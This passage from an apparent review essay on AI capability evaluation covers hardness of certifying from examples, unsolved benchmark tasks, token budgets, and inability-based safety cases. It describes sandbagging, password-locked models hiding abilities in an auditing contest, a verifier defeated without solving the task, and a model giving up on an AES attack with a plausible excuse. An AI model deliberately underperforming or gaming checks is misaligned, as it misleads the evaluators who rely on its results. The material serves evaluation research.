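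One extra gate is enough to make it hard to certify from examples which function a circuit computes. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study threshold circuits, in which each gate compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a set value. They look for the fewest worked examples that distinguish the intended function from every other function a circuit of a given size could compute. For some functions, a modest number is enough. But if the circuits may have one more gate, every function that the smaller circuits could compute needs at least 2ᵗ examples, where t can be any number up to the length of the input.

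The proof uses the extra gate to detect one pattern in t of the input bits and force a fixed output when it appears. The 2ᵗ possible patterns give 2ᵗ faulty circuits, each wrong only on inputs that contain its pattern. A single example can therefore expose at most one of them, so with t = 40, exposing all of them takes more than a trillion examples. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same for a simplified Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with one extra attention head and six extra internal coordinates.

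These faulty circuits could exist, but training might rarely produce anything like them. To examine this, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 small Transformers at each of three number lengths to recognize correct sums. The models passed extensive checks without an error, but further testing found errors in 1 of the 150 models for 8-bit numbers, 10 for 10-bit numbers and 44 for 12-bit numbers. The ten faulty models for 10-bit numbers all failed on different inputs. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed all of them, but an evaluator sampling at random would have needed about 3.01 million of the 3.15 million test examples to have a 95 percent chance of exposing all ten.

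The errors were also extremely rare, with a median of five per faulty model at that length. If the evaluator accepts a small fixed error rate, the exponential requirement no longer applies. However, the number of undetected errors can still be very large when there are many possible inputs.

A model that breaks into only one network in three is still dangerous, so these impossibility results hardly weaken a claim that a model can hack. They matter much more for a claim that it can't, because that claim covers every prompt an attacker might try. The errors in the theorem by Wu and colleagues can also represent inputs on which a model carries out an attack. In that case, an evaluator who sees only failed attacks can't rule out a small set of prompts that would lead to a successful one.

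### When no model passes

Benchmark developers often treat a task that no model passes as evidence of what models can't yet do. In September 2026, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues checked whether this holds for Terminal-Bench 3 in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, using records of 639 tasks and 28,801 runs. No model had honestly passed 125 of the tasks. They ran the following checks on each of these 125 tasks in order, stopping at the first that applied.

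| Outcome | What the records showed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | The task author's own solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure failure | Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the agents' failures | 8 |
| Passable only through the verifier | An attempt defeated the check without solving the task | 4 |
| Certified-unsolved candidate | The reference solution passed every time it was run | 78 |
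| Undecided | Too little evidence that any solution would pass | 21 |

Agents scored zero on two tasks for very different reasons. On one, they failed 33 times, typically after producing about 275,000 tokens of output, though the reference solution passed. On the other, all 18 attempts ended in a technical breakdown before the agent had done any substantial work.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues state that "certified" does not mean intrinsically hard. A passing reference solution shows that the verifier accepts one solution, but the verifier might reject other correct ones. For 53 of the 78 tasks, this evidence comes from a single run. The agents may also have failed at something other than the intended problem, such as installing software. The label applies only to the models, tools and budgets in the records.

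A low pass rate doesn't show why models failed either. Among submissions that reviewers rejected, the average pass rate was 17 percent for tasks with unclear instructions and 18 percent for broken or unpredictable tasks. Genuinely difficult tasks can have similar rates.

### Why a lower bound doesn't help with failures

Even if a task has no defects and a proven lower bound on its difficulty, failing it does not put an upper limit on a model's ability. The model may have far more ability than the task requires and still fail for some other reason.

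A small token budget is a common reason for a model to fail a task it could otherwise solve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that about 8 percent of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model could finish the simulated corporate attack with fewer than 30 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI therefore recommends plotting success against budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached the limit of its ability, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the test's own procedure can also flatten the curve.

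A model can also fail at a task because it doesn't try. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the known attacks on reduced versions of AES, it would not engage with the problem, writing that the cipher was "just genuinely hard" and that there was "nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the program directing its work to search for new ideas, and made progress on six rounds. The researcher asked it to try seven rounds and sent only three more substantive messages over the next three days. These told Claude to look for new attacks rather than easy ones and not to switch to another cipher. Claude went on to find the improved attack, though none of these messages contained any cryptography.

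An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure. The model gave a plausible reason for giving up, that AES is hard, and a task designer would cite the same belief in support of a guarantee. Better prompts alone would probably not have produced the final attack, which took about a billion tokens of output. Similarly, in the work on HAWK, one of two cooperating agents dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, and the other found a way to use it.

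### Models that hold back

A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a possible way to detect it from psychologists, who use multiple-choice tests to check whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 10 or lower would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 tests, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But the method worked poorly on small language models. When told to underperform, they tended to favor particular answer positions rather than avoid the right answers.

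Capture-the-flag tasks can't be checked for deliberate failure by looking for below-chance scores. A 128-bit random flag makes a pass more trustworthy because guessing practically never finds it, but this also puts chance at practically zero, so no score can be lower. A model that deliberately fails gets the same zero as one that can't do the task.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested other methods in a contest where one team built models that hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to identify them. The second team classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five after it was allowed to train them. Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the task brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. But evaluators can't always provide a demonstration. A designer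 who plants a secret in a hard puzzle knows the answer but may have no efficient method to demonstrate, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can train a model on undiscovered kinds of attack. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, aren't yet an adequate substitute because they generalize poorly from one type of deception to another, as *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes.

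Developers can also deliberately make a model fail. When Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, its documentation described a safeguard for requests involving the development of advanced language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the model's performance would silently get worse when a classifier detected such a request. An outside evaluator who tested Fable's skill at AI research under those conditions could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability.

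### The inability argument

Developers nevertheless rely on failures when they argue that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out one standard type, the inability argument. Testers identify ways of causing serious harm and design proxy tasks that any model capable of the harm could also do. If the model fails even after training on the tasks, the developer concludes that it can't cause the harm.

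Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply this to hacking. A developer starts with the easiest attacks that would do unacceptable harm, such as a person without technical expertise using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks and bases the pass mark on how well people at different skill levels perform. The developer then has to show that the model stayed below that mark and that the testers drew out its full ability.

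Let d be the lowest ability that suffices to pass the test, and D the lowest that suffices for the real attack. A model that fails despite doing its best has an ability below d. If d is no greater than D, the model cannot carry out the attack either. A hardness guarantee gives a lower bound on d, but this argument needs an upper bound, D.

Suppose we measure ability by the longest task a model can do, in hours of skilled human work, and the easiest real attack takes 10 hours. A model that fails a 4-hour test can't carry out the attack. But a model whose limit is 12 hours will fail a 20-hour test and still be able to carry out the attack. A proof that the test requires at least 15 hours would show only that failing it can't rule out the attack.

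The designer therefore needs a reduction in the opposite direction from the one behind a hardness guarantee, showing that anyone who can carry out the attack can also pass the test. A natural way to achieve this is to have the test copy a step that the attack requires, but this can go wrong. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before those systems. What made the test hard for that model was unrelated to the skill in question, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

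Even an easy test isn't enough if the real attack is easier than the developer thinks. D has to be the difficulty of the easiest way to cause the harm, including ways nobody has considered, so the argument needs a lower bound on the difficulty of the threat. Cryptographers can offer one, under an assumption, when the only way to cause the harm is to break a particular cipher, but most threats don't depend on breaking a particular cipher.

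Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the difficulty. It argues that a model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled people to cause severe harm covertly, and that Gemini failed tests of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) challenges the first claim with accidents that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. If one change that passes ordinary checks can do that much damage, severe harm may require less stealth than the tests assume, although these accidents don't show that a model could cause it deliberately and undetected.

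Barrett and colleagues also found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in use. They noted that DeepMind had not proved that Gemini wasn't sandbagging.

### Objections and replies

Barnett and Thiergart's objection to relying on failures applies to every inability argument. They partly accept the reply that evaluators worried about misuse only need to get more out of the model than attackers could. Evaluators often have advantages, such as versions of the model without safeguards and permission to retrain it. These advantages shrink if the developer releases the model's weights or someone steals them. A government with its own experts and private collections of software flaws may also do better than any evaluator. The reply doesn't apply to a model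 acting on its own, which might use abilities that no person has managed to draw out.

Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for missed ability by setting conservative thresholds, so that a model counts as too capable well before it is dangerous. This is sensible, but the margin may have to be very large. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber tasks it estimated the leading models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. A developer who had tested with the smaller budget and allowed for a threefold error would still have underestimated that length by more than a factor of two. Goemans and colleagues also recommend retraining the model and improving the prompts and tools until further effort brings little gain. That would catch many cases of poor prompting, though in the AES case the first runs might have looked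 as if they had already reached that point.

A designer can also make the test easier, so that d is clearly below D. But leading models now pass most easy tests. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with the smaller budget. The suite has no task that takes a person longer than 12 hours, so it can no longer produce the failures needed to argue that a model lacks an ability.

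Safety cases can instead rely on other evidence, such as restrictions and monitoring that would prevent harm even if the model were capable of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the DeepMind case in this way. It finds that many doubts about the tests would defeat an argument based only on the model's inability to cause harm, but matter less when the case relies mainly on controls. It also finds strong reasons to drop the inability argument altogether.
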